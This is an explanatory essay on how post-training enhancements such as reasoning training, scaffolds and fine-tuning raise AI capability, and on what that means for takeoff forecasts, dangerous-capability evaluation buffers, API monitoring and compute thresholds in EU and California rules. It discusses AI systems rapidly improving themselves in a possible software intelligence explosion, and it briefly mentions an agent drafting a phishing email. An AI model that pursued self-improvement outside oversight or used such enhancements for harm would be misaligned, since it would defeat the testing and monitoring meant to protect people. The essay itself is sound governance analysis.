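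Epoch AI also tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking for longer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, and Epoch AI treated it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, though it isn't certain that it was. The two effects were roughly equal, so a total gain of 10 means a factor of about 3 from each. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the apparent training effect comes from longer output.

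A bias in the other direction makes the gain from reasoning look too small. Later GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, but the curve is drawn as if all of their improvement came from compute, which overstates the effect of compute.

Epoch AI put the extra training compute for these early reasoning models at less than 20%, an upper limit far above the 1% that was typical for fine-tuning in 2023. The share then rose quickly. In July 2025 xAI described the reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as taking place "at pretraining scale". The 2023 claim that post-training takes little compute still holds for prompts, scaffolds and small fine-tuning runs, but not for the methods behind the biggest recent improvements.

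Those improvements can be large even when the underlying model hardly changes. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, o1's successor. The two had about the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

### From single gains to forecasts

Forecasters often combine the sources of progress into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, data and techniques. If compute grows fourfold in a year and better methods make each operation three times as useful, effective compute grows twelvefold. The compute-equivalent gain is a convenient way to include post-training in this calculation.

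Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and widely read forecast of this kind in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency each add about half an order of magnitude a year. The forecast also included "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has, such as by giving it tools or letting it reason in steps. Aschenbrenner's evidence included the range of 5 to 30 times from the web summary of the 2023 survey. Aschenbrenner gave no yearly rate for unhobbling and acknowledged that it was hard to place on the same scale as the other two.

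In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse did use a rate, an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training improvements are worth a factor of 3 a year, on top of growth in compute and progress in pre-training. That is lower than any of Lifland and colleagues' slopes. The choice of rate matters a great deal, since four years at 3 times a year gives a factor of 81, and four years at 10 times a year gives 10,000.

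Neither rate is well supported. The 2023 survey gives the size of individual gains at one moment, mostly on favourable benchmarks. Estimating a rate from them would require knowing how the techniques combine and how often new ones appear. Multiplying the gains also treats an improvement on a few kinds of task as if it were general.

### Would cheap improvements speed up a takeoff?

If AI systems come to do most AI research, each improved system could help to build the next. A full pre-training run takes months, which would limit how quickly this cycle could repeat if every improvement required one. Post-training improvements can be faster. A better scaffold works on the day someone writes it, and a small fine-tuning run may take hours, so an AI research system could improve itself several times before its developer trains a new base model. Techniques that reduce the compute needed to run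 large models would also let developers run more copies. However, as reinforcement learning runs approach the size of pre-training, the speed advantage shrinks for the most powerful post-training methods.

The base model may limit how fast these cycles can go. Lifland and colleagues think it practically impossible that any amount of post-training could make GPT-2, from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They put the maximum gain on that task below 10,000, which is less than their own weighted total for the average task. If such ceilings exist, post-training speeds up progress between pre-training runs but cannot replace those runs for long. The ceiling may differ by generation, and the evidence is mixed on whether it rises or falls. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 had, while chain of thought and tool use worked better in larger models.

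Experiments also need compute, no matter how fast researchers think. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies if overall progress doubles while training compute grows at its old rate. Better methods would then have to supply all of the extra growth, so they would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before (exactly 3 if compute and methods had contributed equally). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.

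Finding better methods takes research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and combine as in a standard economic production function, progress grows with the square root of labour, so making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to sustain the pace keeps rising. Cotra's rough guess is that about 10 times the labour would be needed in late 2026. The same arithmetic applies to post-training research, but experiments are less of a constraint there because testing a prompt or a scaffold takes much less compute than testing a new pre-training method.

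Davidson later addressed the takeoff question directly in two papers for the research group Forethought. Both count post-training techniques as part of AI software, along with pre-training algorithms and data, and examine what happens if AI automates software research while the supply of chips stays fixed. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson argue that the answer depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if this number is above one, because each improvement then adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and slows if it is below one. They conclude that the number could well be above one.

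In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are judgments about software as a whole. The 2023 gains cannot confirm them because they don't measure the research effort that went into finding each technique.

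### The acceleration of 2026

By late 2026 there was direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured this with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

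METR's staff saw internal measures for both pre-training and reinforcement learning, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the speed-up came from each because of redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, along with the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no strong diminishing returns so far, which is evidence against one of the main factors that could slow a takeoff, but readers have to take that finding largely on trust.

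A rival explanation is that the speedup came mainly from post-training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the same public index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but it showed a similar doubling in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic began using large-scale reinforcement learning later. This would explain the original jump well, and METR thought that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. It explains less well why the faster pace has continued, but METR's reasons for crediting AI with that are redacted.

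The OpenAI data concern pre-training alone. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), whose second author also co-wrote the 2023 survey, analysed 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested these models on unseen text from its own codebase. Until early 2026 the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

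AI assistance is one possible cause of the steep new slope. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits the timing, and it would mean the faster progress is a temporary catch-up rather than a lasting rate.

Either way, the drop shows that pre-training was still a major source of progress in 2026, three years after the survey drew attention to post-training enhancements. The drop gives no information about post-training, because pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Post-training at OpenAI could have stalled or sped up after February 2026 without changing the curve.

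## What do cheap improvements after training mean for AI governance?

Training GPT-4 took about $50 million of compute, according to an Epoch estimate that Davidson and colleagues cite. Few organisations can spend that much. A fine-tuning run that needs 0.01% as much compute costs about $5,000, and a new prompt or scaffold needs no training at all. Far more people can therefore improve a frontier model than build one, and they may improve it in ways its developer did not expect.

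Post-training enhancements that take little compute weaken a popular proposal for regulating AI. Frontier training runs need large numbers of specialised chips, so a government that tracks those chips could find the runs and impose requirements on the companies behind them. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), rules built around pre-training are attractive because they can be fairly light and can focus on well-resourced companies instead of users. But tracking chips would not reveal someone fine-tuning a finished model on a handful of them. Davidson and colleagues want governments to keep rules on large training runs and add ways of governing enhancements and deployment.

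Davidson and colleagues described two ways these improvements can be dangerous. A general improvement also helps with harmful tasks. For example, one early agent researched a person online and drafted a personalised phishing email, though it made several critical mistakes. A narrow improvement can be dangerous in its own field, as when researchers connect a model to equipment for synthesising chemicals.

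### The four recommendations

Davidson and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a model for dangerous capabilities use the best enhancements available, because people who misuse the model will use them too. They also recommend treating the result as a lower bound, since someone may invent a better technique after the test.

The third recommendation is a safety buffer. Protective measures, such as restricting access to the model, should begin at a lower level of capability than the level the developer considers dangerous. The paper's example is Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks. Under these rules, a model with an average success rate of 5% could trigger protective measures.

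It is hard to tell how much future improvement the margin from a low pass mark covers, because that depends on how quickly performance on the dangerous tasks improves with training compute. Suppose the danger begins at a 50% success rate and the developer sets the pass mark at 10%. If success rises by 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute, an enhancement would need a compute-equivalent gain of 100 to cross the gap. If success rises by 40 points, a gain of 10 is enough.

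The last recommendation is to monitor use after release. A company that offers its model through an API, where customers send requests to the company's servers, can analyse the inputs and outputs. If it notices a dangerous enhancement, it can remove features, limit how often a customer uses the model, or cut off access.

Monitoring can shrink the buffer because the buffer only has to cover improvements that arrive before the developer can respond. If new enhancements added a tenfold gain every year, a developer that went two years without checks would need a buffer of 100 times in compute-equivalent terms, while one that checked monthly would need about 1.2 times. Slower improvement would reduce both buffers, but the two-year buffer would still be much larger.

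None of this works once the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are published or stolen. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see the requests or withdraw access. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore has to choose a buffer large enough for every enhancement that anyone might find while the model is still useful.

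### How large should the buffer be?

In March 2024 METR tested this directly. It gave agents built on GPT-4 a set of 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a simple web service or using a browser to answer difficult science questions. The first agent combined the base model, which had only been pre-trained, with a simple scaffold that could run commands and code. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The same scaffold succeeded on 30% with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had post-trained.

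METR then changed the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but this last gain was not statistically significant.

METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they test it. It also tentatively concluded that making a competently fine-tuned model dramatically more capable is not easy, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. AutoGPT and a version of ReAct did worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so a poorly chosen scaffold can lower a score.

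METR's 8-point improvement can be converted very roughly into a compute-equivalent gain. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent raised the score by roughly 25 points, about as much as OpenAI's post-training had. If that step represents ten times the training compute, as Davidson and colleagues assumed when they estimated the gain from LATS, then 8 points correspond to a gain of 10^(8/25), or about 2. This is probably too low, because METR put less effort into its GPT-3.5 agents, which would have widened the gap between the two models.

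Other weaknesses affect the scores themselves. METR chose tasks it expected to be informative for these agents, which may exaggerate the differences between them, and it spent only a day or two on prompting the base model. On the other hand, it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. The tasks were also not especially dangerous, and OpenAI may have done less to optimise GPT-4 for dangerous skills, which would leave outsiders more room to improve them.

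METR's experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Six months after it, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which use a kind of training that METR could not have reproduced through a fine-tuning service. A buffer of 2 chosen in early 2024 would have been far too small for the gain from these models, which Epoch AI later estimated at about 10. Developers can retest their own new releases, so a buffer that is too small matters most for models whose weights are already public.

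Evaluators can allow for some improvements without guessing a number. In its guidelines for elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full capability during testing, METR asks them to sort a model's failures by cause. If the model refuses a task or a bug cuts off its instructions, a little training or a quick repair would solve the problem, so the evaluator fixes it or counts the attempt as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept and training does not help, the attempt still counts as a failure.

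The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. Ideally, another team later tries to prove them wrong. METR had not carried out a full evaluation this way and described its advice as informed guesses. The method is still attractive because evaluators account for foreseeable improvements during the test, so the safety margin only has to cover the rest.

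Newer evidence covers only scaffolds. METR's best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model can complete it about half the time. Some readers suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds understated time horizons, since Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised their coding products, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this suspicion on two models from 2025.

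METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often Claude Code and Codex outperformed its own scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of samples. GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5% of samples when compared with Triframe, a METR scaffold that compares several possible actions before each step. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

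The products may have been at a disadvantage, because people mostly use them interactively. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, though there was no user. METR also thought that small changes to its versions of the two products might improve them moderately. The test's main limit is that it compared good scaffolds only with each other. It is decent evidence that the choice among them mattered little for these models, but it didn't cover fine-tuning or a scaffold designed for one dangerous task. The same tasks also can't reveal much about stronger models, since METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the set as nearly saturated.

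### Two readings of the 2023 paper

Later writers on governance have used the 2023 survey to support different views of how much enhancements can improve a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as an initial filter for deciding which models regulators should examine. They argue for counting only pre-training compute, because scaling laws are based on it and fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%. They add that developers and their customers fine-tune a model so often that measuring compute again after each round would be impractical. To allow for enhancements, regulators could instead set the threshold with a buffer of about an order of magnitude.

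The 2023 paper sets no limit on how much post-training enhancements can improve a model. Its conclusion describes the total room for improvement as unclear and leaves the question of whether there is a ceiling to future research. Heim and Koessler nevertheless cite the paper for the view that enhancements are unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others or skip multiple generations of compute scaling. They also describe the gains as "up to" 5 to 20 times, but most gains in the paper are above 5 and some are above 20. Their view has better support from another argument they make, that some enhancements work better on larger models, so the larger model tends to stay ahead.

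Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), a team from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, write in *Position* that empirical research shows specialised datasets can produce improvements equivalent to 1,000 times the pre-training compute. They cite Davidson and colleagues, who ran no experiments and report no such general result. The closest figure in that paper is an extrapolated gain of 1,700 times for Minerva's fine-tuning on one mathematics benchmark, where the direct comparison supports only a gain of more than 67 times.

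Minerva is also an odd example for Goemans and colleagues to use. They are discussing restricted assets that a government might combine with a model, such as classified data or unpublished information about pathogens, whereas Minerva learned from scientific papers. Secret data could still make a model much more dangerous, but the 2023 paper doesn't estimate how much.

### What current rules and policies count

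The EU's AI Act counts all the compute used to train a general-purpose model, although Heim and Koessler advise counting only pre-training. If the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

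The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this threshold as generally covering all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used to train a teacher or reward model does not count, nor does compute used for failed experiments or safety tests.

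Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning that adds 1% leaves the total well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, even if it improves the model as much as ten times the pre-training compute would have. Reinforcement learning on the same scale as pre-training doubles the total to 1.6 × 10²⁵ and crosses the threshold. The EU's method therefore accounts for the compute-heavy post-training of recent years better than a count of pre-training alone, but the low-compute techniques in the 2023 survey barely change the total. The Commission also accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, which is more than most of those techniques would add.

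Prompts and scaffolds add nothing to training compute. But the European Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's life, and providers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk throughout. The EU AI Act can therefore cover cheap improvements that the original provider makes to these models, regardless of how much compute the improvements use.

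The Commission generally applies a different test to outsiders who modify another company's model. According to the law firm Freshfields, it assumes that they become providers when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. No fine-tuning in the 2023 survey came close to that threshold. Minerva's used the most compute, at about 10%. The threshold spares thousands of small businesses from rules meant for frontier developers, but it also exempts the wider group of people that Davidson and colleagues were worried about. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will follow their interpretation of the Act when enforcing it. According to its overview page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

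California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It also counts the computing power a developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes.

Companies' own policies could fill some of the gaps, and Davidson and colleagues wanted them to include a buffer for future enhancements. According to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers test whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability and commit to stronger security and safeguards when it does. Acting before a model reaches that level effectively creates a buffer, but its size depends on what each company means by "approaching".

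According to Goemans and colleagues, developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than what the most is that it could ever do. That is easier to test, and a long enough period could include techniques that nobody has invented yet. But neither METR's comparison nor this description shows that the main developers still leave a margin for such techniques.

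### Governing more than the model

Goemans and colleagues argue that governance focuses too heavily on testing a model before release. They use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model, such as longer thinking, tools and scaffolds, and access to restricted assets. In one example, a method that repeatedly combines a model's own answers let a 4-billion-parameter open model perform about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. If open models can catch up with closed ones in this way, safeguards on the closed models offer less protection.

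Some of the paper's proposals extend current practice. Developers would watch public leaderboards and code repositories for new techniques, and test a released model again when one appears. They would also share information about threats, work with national security agencies on tests that need secret data, and try to forecast how much an enhanced model will outperform its base model.

Other proposals assign duties to more organisations. A company that builds a coding agent far more capable than its underlying model would run its own safety tests. Regulators could examine how a developer makes decisions as well as what its models can do. AI agents could carry identifiers so that investigators can trace their actions. Cloud companies could verify customers' identities and look for signs of misuse, such as an unusual surge in computing combined with suspicious content. Some misuse will get through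 anyway, so society should also prepare for it, for example by having DNA suppliers screen orders.

One objection is that the base model still limits what any enhancement can achieve. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. One example is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that found a previously unknown software flaw. But they argue that cheaper access lets more people use dangerous capabilities, even if the best achievable performance stays the same.

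That reply is convincing when the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a particular weapon. It is weaker when safety depends on who has the better model, as it often does in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same enhancements on stronger models. The problem's urgency also depends on how large the gains are. The paper gives examples but no systematic measurements, and its authors call for better measurement.

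Critics may also consider the alternatives premature or unworkable. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this criticism, acknowledging that identity checks by cloud companies may conflict with privacy law, heavy computing may be too common to look suspicious, and licensing could protect large companies from competitors. They still want to start preparing before testing at release has clearly failed.

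This is a good reason to study the more ambitious proposals, but not yet to adopt them all. The case for retesting released models is the strongest, because retesting needs no new institution and directly addresses the problem Davidson and colleagues identified in 2023. Once the weights are public, though, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, so a second test can only warn people about the danger.
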